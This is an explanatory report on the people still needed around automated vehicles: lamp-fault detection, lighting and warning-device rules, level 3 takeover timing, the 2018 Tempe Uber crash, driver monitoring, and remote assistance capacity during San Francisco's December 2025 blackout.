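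The letter also cites reports that the manual overrides, meant for public safety workers, "did not work as designed", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Lurie wants a working override and proof that the cars can cope with large incidents. An override would help clear a junction blocked by a car that can't handle the situation, but it can't move a car with an empty battery. Some residents want robotaxis off the streets during big events. Smith, the law professor, told ABC7 San Francisco that this might work in the short term but not permanently, because people such as hospital staff still have to get to work.

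### Finding a dead lamp

A gauge shows when the battery is low, but a dead headlight can easily go unnoticed. A human driver might see a dark patch on the road ahead or a lopsided reflection in a shop window, while a driverless car usually has to rely on an electrical measurement to detect the fault.

A failed ordinary bulb is simple to detect. A 55-watt bulb on a 12-volt supply draws about 4.6 amps, and the current drops to zero when the filament breaks. A control unit that switches the lamp on and measures no current can report the fault immediately. Many drivers have heard a version of this check, when an indicator clicks twice as fast because one of its bulbs has failed.

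LED headlights are harder to monitor because each contains many small light sources. If one fails, the total current may barely change, so the electronics have to measure the voltage across each group. Electrical tests also can't show whether the light reaches the road, because a lamp covered in mud or knocked out of line by a minor bump still draws its normal current. Snow is a particular problem on LEDs because they give off much less heat at the front than old bulbs, so it doesn't melt. Catching these faults requires a visual check by a person or a camera, perhaps at the depot gate.

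A self-driving car needs working lights even if it finds its way by lidar, which supplies its own light and works in complete darkness. The cameras still need some light, for instance to read a sign, and the car's lights show other people where it is. Making the car noticeable is one of the six parts of the driving task in J3016, so a car with no tail lights at night is failing at part of the driving even if all its sensors work.

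If a car's brake lights fail, the driver behind has to notice that the gap is closing. Suppose that takes one second longer than noticing brake lights. At 13.4 metres per second (30 mph), the car behind travels another 13 metres before its driver brakes. A single dead headlight is less serious, but an oncoming driver may mistake the car for a motorcycle and leave too little room.

*Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles* lists failed lighting, along with failed cameras, lidars and onboard computers, among the mechanical faults that can contribute to a collision. The proposal, however, separates sensors from lamps. The taxonomy's grouping seems better for the first minutes after a lamp fails, when the car has to decide whether to keep going.

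### When the car may finish its trip

That decision depends mainly on which lamp has failed and how dark it is. Engineers could write the response in advance, as they do for a failed lidar. A simple version might be:

| What has failed | In daylight | After dark |
|---|---|---|
| One headlight | Finish the trip, then go for repair | Let the passenger out at the next safe place and park |
| Both headlights | Finish the trip, then go for repair | Pull over, off the road if possible |
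| One of three brake lights | Finish the trip, then go for repair | Let the passenger out at the next safe place and park |
| All brake lights | Pull over | Pull over |

In Britain, the Road Vehicles Lighting Regulations 1989 forbid using a vehicle with even one defective lamp. They make an exception between sunrise and sunset if the lamp failed during the current journey, or if someone has arranged to have it repaired as quickly as is reasonable. A computer can check these conditions, since it can log when the lamp failed, look up the time of sunset and book the repair.

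US federal rules for commercial vehicles require more judgement. A truck found to be unsafe while on the road may continue only to the nearest place where someone can safely repair it, and only if that is less hazardous to the public than leaving it where it is. For a truck with no tail lights on an unlit motorway, both choices are hazardous. Which is less so depends on the width of the shoulder, the traffic and the distance to the next exit. A program could estimate these from its map and sensors, but a remote person's opinion might well be useful, and there may be a few minutes to ask for it once the truck is on the shoulder.

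### Who has to keep the vehicle roadworthy

An ordinary driver has to drive properly and make sure the vehicle is fit to drive. Drivers rarely have reason to think of these as separate duties, but once a machine does the driving, the law has to specify who is responsible for keeping the vehicle fit to drive.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 explicitly separates responsibility for how the car drives from the driver's other duties. A person who sits in a self-driving car and could take control, but isn't controlling it, is the *user-in-charge*. If the car speeds or runs a red light while it is driving itself, the user-in-charge has not committed an offence. They still have the driver's other duties, including insurance and roadworthiness. So if a headlight fails while a level 3 car is driving itself, the user-in-charge is still responsible for the lamp. The car should alert them to the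 failure, because the same law lets them stop watching the road.

When nobody in the car is in charge, the Act requires a licensed operator, a company responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. A separate company may be responsible for the self-driving system and have to ensure that it can still drive safely and legally. A dead headlight seems to be the operator's responsibility, and a faulty lidar at least partly the system company's. A dim headlight that prevents a camera from reading signs could be either company's. The British government has aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, and its detailed regulations will have to settle such cases.

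American rules for commercial vehicles are older and assume a driver. Before setting off, the driver must be satisfied that the truck is in safe working order. At the end of the day, the driver reports any defects in a list of parts that includes the lights and tyres. The company that runs the truck must also inspect, maintain and repair it. Without a driver, the daily checks have to be done at the yard. In 2022 the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of North American inspectors and officials, approved a scheme in which specially trained staff inspect a driverless truck before dispatch. The truck then signals to roadside officers that it has passed. Most robotaxis are too small for these federal rules, so state law covers their lights.

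A human inspection before dispatch is a good way to find a muddy or misaligned lamp, but it can't catch a bulb that fails an hour later. A fleet also needs an electrical check, which covers different faults.

### Warning triangles for driverless trucks

American law also requires a truck driver who stops on a highway or its shoulder for anything other than normal traffic to get out within ten minutes and put warning devices on the road, usually reflective triangles. One goes about 10 feet from the truck and others about 100 feet away, in both directions. No self-driving system can do this, and Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026) describes how the rule became an obstacle for Aurora, a company that runs driverless trucks, and how the problem ended.

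In 2023 Aurora asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates interstate trucking, to let it use flashing beacons on the cab instead. FMCSA refused in December 2024, partly because the plan lacked monitoring. Aurora sued, then dropped the case in 2025 after the agency granted it temporary permission. On 7 October 2026 FMCSA gave a five-year exemption to Aurora and to any other operator of level 4 trucks that notifies the agency and meets the conditions.

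According to *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (2026), the amber beacons must be visible from the front and rear and come on within five minutes, and the ordinary hazard lights must stay on too. Operators must report a crash within five days if it happens when the beacons should have been on, and must report on their operations every year. The beacons also need backup power, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos autorizó a los camiones sin conductor a prescindir de los triángulos de advertencia* (2026).

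The main opponent is the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents small trucking businesses. Its members have an obvious interest in keeping drivers in trucks, but some of its objections are good. In 2023 it argued that beacons wouldn't work within 500 feet of a curve, according to Land Line's *Driverless trucks seek exemption to avoid regulatory roadblock*. A driver can walk back and put a triangle where approaching traffic will see it before the bend, but the beacons are fixed to the cab.

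One truck driver, quoted in Land Line's *Driverless truck fleets could expand with FMCSA exemption* (2026), similarly says that triangles are meant to give advance warning, not just to be visible. At 65 mph, a triangle 100 feet behind the truck adds about one second of warning, and one at 200 feet, the distance the rule sets for divided highways, adds about two. On a straight road, though, drivers can see a bright beacon from much further than 200 feet away. Infobae reports that in studies FMCSA reviewed, drivers braked or changed lanes further from the stopped truck when it had beacons, and at night they also passed it more slowly.

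The association also asked what happens if the beacons fail or the truck is on its side. FMCSA replied that people also knock triangles over, misplace them or are too badly hurt after a crash to put them out, and that it had no data showing that beacons fail more often. That is a fair reply, but there is little data on beacons. During the trial, 34 trucks drove over 500,000 miles, and their beacons were on for a total of nearly ten hours without a fault. If failures come at random, the beacons could still fail every three or four hours on average and go ten hours without a fault by chance. The studies of how drivers react are much stronger evidence than the trial.

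The triangle rule relied on a driver to notice that the truck had stopped, set out the warning and judge where to put it. A self-driving truck can detect that it has stopped and switch on a beacon sooner than anyone could walk 100 feet along a motorway. It also spares a person that dangerous walk. But the beacon doesn't replace the driver's judgement about where to put the warning. FMCSA has in effect accepted this loss for five years while it collects crash reports.

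### Doors left ajar

A robotaxi with a full battery and working lights may still be unable to move because a passenger didn't shut the door. Jacobs explains in *Robotaxis can drive themselves, but still pay humans $20* that Waymo's cars stay put if a sensor shows that a door is even partly unlatched. A jammed seat belt can also stop one. The car detects the open door correctly and has no difficult decision to make, but it can't close the door itself.

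Waymo pays people to come and close its cars' doors. One towing company near Los Angeles told reporters in December 2025 that it got up to three calls a week to close a door or tow a car that had lost power before reaching a charger. Waymo says door problems are not too common. Another towing operator said that finding the car can take ten minutes to an hour. The car may block a street during that time, even though closing the door takes two seconds.

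The easiest remedy is for a passenger or passer-by to shut the door, and Waymo tries to teach its riders to do so. A more reliable remedy is a sliding door that opens and closes by itself. When Jacobs wrote, Waymo was testing vehicles from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr that have such doors. They should prevent most of these calls, although someone would presumably still have to free a bag strap caught in the door.

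### Human by nature, or only for now

One view is that events like these will always need people, because driving is only part of a driver's job. In a 2024 interview that Gazetteer SF quotes, Koopman compared the driver to a ship's captain and asked who the captain is when the computer can only navigate traffic. A captain deals with whatever happens, including problems that nobody listed in advance, and new problems will always come up because cars wear out and passengers leave things in doors.

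The opposing view is that people are needed only because engineers and lawmakers designed cars, chargers and rules around a driver, so changing the equipment can eliminate the job. The charging cable, for example, has a handle for a human hand, and the warning triangle comes in a box for someone to carry. Experience in 2026 gives this view considerable support, because the most promising solutions mostly don't copy what a person does. Nobody has built a robot to walk along the shoulder with a triangle, and the self-closing door and the charging pad also remove the need for someone to shut the door or plug in the cable. Rocsys's arm does copy the hand, but it has the advantage of working with existing cars and chargers.

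Headlights are the hardest case for this view. Engineers can make lamps last longer or fit a spare, just as they fit a second computer, so that a failure rarely interrupts a trip. But someone eventually has to replace the lamp, and that is harder to automate than charging. A charging robot makes one movement towards one kind of socket, while replacing a headlight on some cars requires removing the front bumper. Mechanics will probably still do this work well after people have stopped plugging in cars themselves.

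Legal responsibility will probably stay with people and companies for even longer, and there are good reasons to want it to. But this gives little support to the proposed division, because being accountable for an event is different from having to deal with it at the time. A company is responsible for how its car brakes for a pedestrian, just as it is for a flat battery, but that doesn't mean a human should operate the brakes.

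Automating charging can also remove a chance for a human to spot faults. Someone who walks around a car to plug it in at the depot may notice a cracked lens or a soft tyre. Rocsys says staff can clean and inspect cars while its arm charges them, but they will now do so only if the operator assigns someone to do it.

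## Handing the driving to a person in the car

A person who takes over the driving has to do so while the car is moving, possibly at motorway speed, and may have been watching a film. How many seconds that person needs largely determines which events a level 3 car can hand over.

### The request

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets detailed rules for a takeover. It covers level 3 features for motorways and similar roads, which ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The first version limited the feature to 60 km/h. The current one allows up to 130 km/h (81 mph) if the car can change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place.

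Suppose a car doing 130 km/h meets roadworks that it can't handle. The regulation sets this timetable:

| Time since the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a warning light, adds a sound or vibration, switches off any film on its own screens, and keeps driving |
| 4 s at the latest | Makes the warning stronger, including a vibration |
| 10 s at the earliest | If nobody has taken over, turns on the hazard lights and begins to stop |
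| About 19 s | Comes to rest, if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared |

Meanwhile the driver has to look up, work out what the alarm means, put down whatever they are holding, find the wheel and pedals, and check the traffic. Touching the wheel switches the system off only if the car also detects that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road ahead or in a mirror. The driver can also override the system by steering or braking firmly enough while holding the wheel.

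If nobody responds to the car's request to take over, the car stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane. It stays there until someone drives it away.

For an event known in advance, such as its motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before it gets there. At 130 km/h it travels 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 while braking, so it must issue the request more than half a kilometre ahead.

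The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available. If the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second, the car asks the driver to take over. The car must also detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or head movements, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it gives a warning, followed within 15 seconds by a request to take over. A driver who nods off could therefore sleep for about 55 seconds, or two kilometres at top speed, before the car begins to stop. This matters mainly if something breaks during that time.

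In June, a UN forum approved broader rules, the first global ones for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Regulation 185, the version that lets countries recognise each other's approvals, isn't in force yet. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of 30 July.

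Autocrypt's *The UN GTR for ADS* says that the new framework separates features that need a fallback user from those that don't, and that the car must check that the user is ready before it hands over control. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the drafters chose to rely more on a company's safety case and on monitoring after launch than on pass-or-fail tests. Manufacturers may therefore have to justify how long they give the user to take over, which would be an improvement if regulators examine the evidence closely.

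### How long people take

The largest review of takeover times is probably *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), in which Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies, many of them in driving simulators. The average time from the request to the driver's first action was about 2.7 seconds, with averages for different experiments ranging from 0.7 seconds to almost 20. Drivers responded later when they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road, and sooner when the situation was urgent or they had practised a takeover.

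A ten-second limit has to work for slow drivers as well as for the average driver, who takes 2.7 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017) tested 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph, with no emergency. The median response took about 4.6 seconds for people who were sitting idle and 6.1 for people who were reading. The slowest response took nearly 26 seconds. If one driver in 100 needs more than ten seconds, and a fleet of private cars issues 50,000 takeover requests a day, 500 of those requests will end with the car starting to stop by itself.

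These times also end too early, because they stop at the driver's first action, and a driver can grab the wheel without knowing whether there is a lorry in the next lane. Drivers can look at the road quickly, but they have to watch the other vehicles for a while to work out which are closing in and how fast. In another simulator study, *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation handed over control, during which a car at 70 mph travels more than a kilometre.

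Unsteady steering on an empty motorway is mostly harmless, so not every request needs to allow 40 seconds. But a driver who takes over because of roadworks has to merge, brake and read temporary signs while their steering is still unsteady. Koopman (2021) argues in *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* that ten seconds clearly isn't enough for complex situations at higher speeds. The regulation's speed limit was 60 km/h at the time and has since more than doubled, but the regulation still allows ten seconds.

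### Which events can wait for a driver

The table compares these takeover times with the time that each event allows, using the worked examples from earlier sections.

| Event | Time available to act | Can the car hand it over? |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead at 30 mph | About half a second before hard braking must begin | No |
| A turn across oncoming traffic | As long as necessary at the line, about four seconds once the turn begins | Only before the turn |
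| A tyre bursts at 67 mph | Under a second before the car may leave its lane | Not the first correction |
| A lidar fails and other sensors cover for it | Ten seconds or more | Yes, with an automatic stop if nobody responds |
| A headlight fails after dark | Often a few minutes | Yes |
| The battery runs low | Often more than an hour | Yes |

Under Regulation 157, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must similarly act by itself to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view. During an emergency manoeuvre, it may delay letting the driver switch the system off until the danger has passed. A startled driver who grabs the wheel at that moment could easily make things worse.

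The rules disagree about who should handle a burst tyre. J3016 lets a level 3 car leave it to the person, on the grounds that anyone would feel the car pull to one side. Koopman doubts this because he has seen people drive on a completely flat tyre without noticing. Someone absorbed in a game is even less likely to notice. A driver who does feel the jolt still needs time to grip the wheel and look around, and in dense traffic the car may hit a nearby vehicle first.

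The United Nations regulation lists a sudden loss of tyre pressure as a severe failure, for which the car may begin to stop at once instead of waiting ten seconds. A car with a severe failure may no longer meet all the other requirements, but it must still aim for a safe handover. This approach is closer to the proposal's procedural layer than J3016 is, and seems more realistic.

A single failed sensor normally doesn't count as severe, so the driver gets the full ten seconds to take over. This kind of fault suits a level 3 handover because the car can usually give the person the time they need.

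A low battery leaves plenty of time for a takeover but doesn't require one. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) distinguishes taking full control from smaller interventions, such as pausing an automatic parking manoeuvre while children walk past or temporarily changing one of its settings. Choosing a charger is also a small intervention. The traveller can do it from the back seat, without a driving licence, while the car keeps driving.

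### Watching the whole time

Someone supervising a level 2 car, by contrast, may get no request to take over, because the usual reason to step in is that the car has failed to detect something. The supervisor has to notice it and realise that the car hasn't.

Suppose a level 2 car is approaching a stationary lorry at 30 metres per second. To stop comfortably, braking at 3 metres per second squared, it would have to start 150 metres away, or five seconds from the lorry at its current speed. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it could start as late as 64 metres away, or 2.1 seconds. A supervisor who expects the car to brake comfortably therefore has 2.9 seconds between the first sign that it may not brake and the last chance to stop. If moving a foot to the brake and pressing it takes one second, that leaves 1.9 seconds to decide that the car isn't going to brake, a decision that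 someone driving the car themselves would never have to make.

Supervising the car also gets harder as the car gets better. A driver soon learns to expect dangerous mistakes if the system makes one every 100 miles, but if it makes one every 10,000 miles, many drivers will see only about one a year, after months of watching the road without needing to step in. Koopman says it is well known that people are bad at supervising automation, and that they get worse at it as the automation improves. Google saw this in 2013, when it let employees try a motorway system that they were supposed to supervise. Cameras recorded them using their phones, putting on make-up and falling asleep. The company, whose project later became Waymo, dropped the feature and concentrated on cars that don't need a driver.

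Herrmann argues that people shouldn't have to monitor an AI system in detail, and that if they routinely have to step in, it would be better to replace or reconfigure the system. By that standard, level 2 is a poor design, but regulators have kept it and are letting it do more. Under United Nations rules for driver assistance, the driver remains responsible. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed an extension of the rules that permits previously restricted features. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, criticises the extension as an opening for risky "Level 2++" technology.

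### The crash in Tempe

The best-known failure of constant supervision happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing. An operator was sitting behind the wheel to supervise. The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash reconstructs the final seconds:

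| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | It switches repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.2 s | It recognises that a collision is imminent, and holds back its response for one second |
| 0.2 s | It sounds an alert and begins to slow down |
| 0.02 s | The operator takes hold of the wheel |

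The car was traveling at about 44 mph when it detected the pedestrian and 39 mph when it hit her. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier movements, so it never detected that she was walking steadily into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms kept making its cars brake hard. During that second, only the operator could brake, and the car did not alert her to this. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its experimental system was driving.

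The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for most of the last six seconds and looked up about one second before the impact.

The NTSB thought that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact. The arithmetic supports this. A car travelling at 44 mph needs about 62 metres to stop, allowing a generous 1.75 seconds to respond and braking at 7 metres per second squared. The car was about 110 metres away when the system first detected Herzberg.

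The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for assessing the risks of its testing poorly and having no adequate way to deal with operators who came to trust the car too much. The previous autumn, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which made it much easier for the operator to watch television. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings.

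### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions a person must meet to reduce the risks of an automated system. The person needs *causal power*, the ability to make a real difference to what happens; *epistemic access*, enough knowledge of the situation and of what to do about it; *self-control*, the ability to decide on an action and carry it out; and *fitting intentions*, which roughly means wanting to prevent the harm.

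The operator in Tempe could clearly have intervened, since the brake pedal worked. She could also have seen Herzberg through the windscreen, but the car didn't indicate that it was having trouble classifying something ahead, and its alert came far too late to help. An earlier alert might have made up for some of her inattention. With 1.2 seconds left before impact, though, even an attentive person could have done little more than reduce the speed of the collision.

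The third condition, self-control, is the hardest to judge. Sterz and colleagues define it to include the ability to keep paying attention. Their example is a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job that could be so uneventful that a normal person can't help letting their mind wander. The oversight would then be ineffective even if the person meant well. An operator who drives the same roads alone every night, and rarely has to intervene, is in much the same position.

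But streaming a show goes well beyond a wandering mind, because it was a choice and Uber's rules forbade using a phone. It could therefore count as a failure of the fourth condition instead. The operator surely didn't want anyone to get hurt, but the role requires wanting to do the tedious work of avoiding a crash.

The distinction affects who is to blame, since Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible. If no ordinary person could have stayed attentive, the operator was at most partly responsible, and much of the blame belongs to the company that designed the job. If she could have stayed attentive and chose not to, she was responsible. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber criminally, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

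Both explanations are probably partly right. She could have put the phone away that night. But a company that employs many operators for thousands of hours should expect some of them to give in to boredom, and Uber had removed the colleague who might have noticed.

### Can monitoring keep people watching?

Defenders of supervised driving can reply that the Tempe crash shows the danger of leaving the operator unmonitored. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars and began monitoring operators in real time. Private cars have no second operator, but a camera can track the driver's eyes and trigger an alarm when the driver looks away for too long.

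Cameras monitor drivers better than the older method, which checks for small forces on the steering wheel. The American Automobile Association compared the two on a motorway in 2022, using cars from four manufacturers. When drivers looked down with their hands off the wheel, the camera-based systems warned them about 50 seconds sooner on average. When drivers tried to evade the monitoring, they stayed distracted for about five times as much of the drive in cars that only sensed the wheel as in cars with cameras.

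Drivers can also learn to stop a warning without staying attentive. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on 14 people who had driven a Tesla for more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. They received 3,858 reminders to pay attention and typically responded within about three seconds, often just by nudging the wheel. Over time they got better at responding before the warnings escalated, and many then went back to what they had been doing.

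More worryingly, drivers can fail to take over even when they are watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 people supervise a very reliable car on a test track for half an hour. The car then failed to avoid an obstacle in its lane, either a stationary car or a large bag. The researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of them still crashed. Many were looking straight at the obstacle and apparently expected the car to deal with it.

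A camera can check where a driver is looking, but not whether they have realised that they need to act. Monitoring is still worth having in any level 2 car, because a driver looking at a phone has almost no chance of reacting in time. But it can't make the driver a dependable backup when the software misses a pedestrian.

A second automatic system can do that job better. The SUV in the Tempe crash already had its own emergency braking, which didn't need anyone to be watching. Volvo later simulated the crash with that system switched on, varying how Herzberg moved. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 runs and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. These are the manufacturer's own simulations, so they may overstate how well the system works.

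## Remote assistants and roadside crews

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so anyone who helps it must work remotely or travel to the car. Remote assistants have an advantage over someone in the driver's seat because the car has often slowed down or stopped before it needs an answer. But they haven't seen the last few minutes of the drive, and thousands of other cars may need help from the same small team.

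### From question to answer

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies to ask how their remote staff work. Their replies describe a remote assistance request in fair detail, although the companies were answering a critic and left out a lot.

A car sends a request when its software meets a situation where human judgement might help, such as an unusual road closure (Aurora, 2026). Waymo's cars also send requests as an extra check when the software could confidently go ahead by itself, according to Waymo's reply. The request goes to an available assistant whom the company has certified for that kind of question.

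The assistant then has to work out what is happening. At Zoox, another robotaxi company, the assistant's screen shows what the car has detected and its next planned action, and the assistant can hear what the car's microphones pick up.

In the simplest cases, a remote assistant confirms that the car is empty or clean. In others, the assistant answers a yes-or-no question about the road, and in the most complex, suggests a path around an obstacle. May Mobility, which runs driverless vehicles for cities and transit agencies, also lets the car propose a manoeuvre outside its normal behaviour for an assistant to approve.

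The car treats the assistant's answer as advice. In one of Waymo's examples, an assistant suggested a path, but the car had detected a cyclist about to enter that path and waited until the road was clear. Every company told Markey that its cars would reject dangerous advice. But a car can do that only if its own sensors detect the danger. If an assistant wrongly tells it that a road is open, the car may have no way to check.

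While the car waits for a remote assistant to answer, it keeps controlling its own steering and brakes, and the software often resolves the question before anyone answers. Waymo says this happens with the vast majority of requests, and that an answer takes seconds on average. If nobody responds, Aurora's trucks should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Waymo's cars look for somewhere to pull over if they lose the connection.

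After a collision, a Waymo car alerts a remote assistant within about a tenth of a second, but it pulls over with or without the assistant's confirmation. A Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman along the road because it pulled over after a collision without waiting for human input. Waymo's approach is safe only if the software can reliably rule out that someone is under the car.

The delay in the connection probably gets more attention than it deserves. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the seven replies, treats the difference as a safety risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But an extra tenth of a second matters very little when someone needs several seconds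 to answer a question about a stationary car. Long delays are more worrying, and a median doesn't show them. May Mobility's usual delay is 100 to 140 milliseconds, but its worst is 500.

### Advice and remote driving

Waymo and Tesla both say their robotaxis drive themselves, but Tesla's remote staff can do considerably more than Waymo's. The table is based on the two companies' letters to Markey, dated 17 February and 26 March 2026.

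| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start a session | The car | The car or a rider |
| What staff can do | Answer questions and suggest paths | Give advice, change the car's path or destination, nudge it forwards or backwards, unlock its doors, restart its systems |
| Remote driving | None so far | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| Where staff work | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Austin and Palo Alto |
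| Staff on duty | About 70 | Not given |

Tesla's staff can take control remotely only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and only after they have tried everything else. Tesla says this lets them move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a crew. Under J3016, this counts as remote driving, however brief it is.

Needing a person's help doesn't automatically make the system level 3, because the car may already have completed its own fallback. A classification above level 3 is harder to defend if the car has stopped somewhere dangerous and needs the person to get it out, because the person is then arguably finishing the fallback.

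If a Waymo car stops on a fast road in the lane next to the shoulder, a specially trained employee can use a tool to prompt it to creep forwards at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. Waymo says nobody has used the tool outside training. If someone did, it would be hard to argue that the car had completed its own fallback, at least by Smith's test of where people should expect a car to stop.

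The speed limits make sense because a remote person responds slowly. With the 1.75-second response time assumed earlier, a car travels just under 8 metres at 10 mph before its brakes come on, and about 1.6 metres at 2 mph. Eight metres is a long way in a crowded junction, so the person still needs the car's sensors to guard against a collision.

Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the car and its assistant are acceptably safe together. J3016 doesn't support his use of "driver", and answering a question is different from steering a car. But he is right that the safety of the car and assistant together matters, because a wrong answer can send a car into danger just as a steering mistake can.

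### How many cars a team can serve

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If each handles one request at a time, the assistants can serve about 2.3% of the fleet at once.

Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars need help. The team keeps up as long as

T ≥ N × s / A

where T is the average time between one car's requests, N is the number of cars, s is the time an assistant spends on each request and A is the number of assistants. With 3,000 cars, 70 assistants and one minute per request, T is about 43 minutes. If each car sends a request more often than that on average, a queue builds up.

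One minute is an assumption, and Waymo says a typical exchange lasts only seconds. At 15 seconds per request, the team could keep up if each car needed help every 11 minutes. Some of the 3,000 cars are also charging or parked at any given time. But dealing with the police after a collision can occupy someone for much longer, and not every assistant may answer every kind of question.

Waiting times alone give a manager little warning that a large team is near capacity, because they can stay short until the assistants are almost fully occupied and then rise abruptly. If requests arrive at random and take a minute each on average, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about three seconds when 70 assistants are busy 90% of the time. The average wait is about half a minute when they are busy 98% of the time, and it keeps growing if requests arrive faster than the team can handle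 them.

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 cars. If 70 assistants spent one minute on each request, each car could ask for help only once every 4.8 hours on average. Waymo says that requests per mile have already fallen substantially and that it will adjust its staffing. Outsiders can't check whether these changes will be enough, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars need assistance.

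The queueing formula also assumes that one car's request has nothing to do with another's. A blackout breaks that assumption completely.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes, though, a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go and waits at the junction for the answer.

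Waymo (2026) described the evening in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The city's transport agency gave its own account two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The table combines both accounts.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Signals start to go dark, and Waymo's cars have little trouble with them for several hours |
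| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo car in the way, which firefighters have to move |
| About 5 pm | Requests rise far above their usual level, and answers take longer |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire engine, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
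| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The Voice of San Francisco explains that some cars stopped more than once, but some news reports counted each stop as a separate car and reported more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo adds that the 1,593 stops include some in ordinary traffic jams, so the figure exaggerates the problem at dark signals.

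Waymo didn't publish the number of requests or how many assistants were on duty that evening, so the capacity formula can give only a rough estimate. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If all the crossings happened in the six hours before the service stopped, and each took an assistant one minute, they would have kept about 19 assistants busy on average. A team of 70 could probably have managed that, so the requests must have come in a burst, taken much longer than a minute, or gone to only part of the team.

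A burst can cause trouble with even a few hundred cars. Suppose 300 cars are in the dark area, each reaches a dark signal after every five minutes of driving, and each needs one minute of an assistant's time there. If the rest of the fleet leaves 30 assistants free, they can answer 30 cars a minute, so each car gets an answer once every ten minutes. It drives for five of those minutes and stands at a junction for the other five, so about 150 cars are standing still at any moment.

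Those cars also hold up the traffic behind them, which may include other robotaxis. Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noticed some robotaxis blocking others in pictures from that evening. Someone may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the company handles each request separately.

Reducing the number of requests is usually better than adding staff, though more staff would have helped. In the example, 50 free assistants could just about keep up. Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives its cars the context to cross dark junctions with fewer requests. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. The company says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was much smaller. Reducing them seems reasonable, since the cars had already crossed thousands of dark signals that day.

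This solution works for blackouts because engineers now know to expect them. An earthquake or a flood could cause the next surge, and the city wants companies to plan and rehearse for much larger emergencies. Whatever the cause, the cars will all need the same assistants at once, which is the same weakness as connecting a car's two computers to one power supply.

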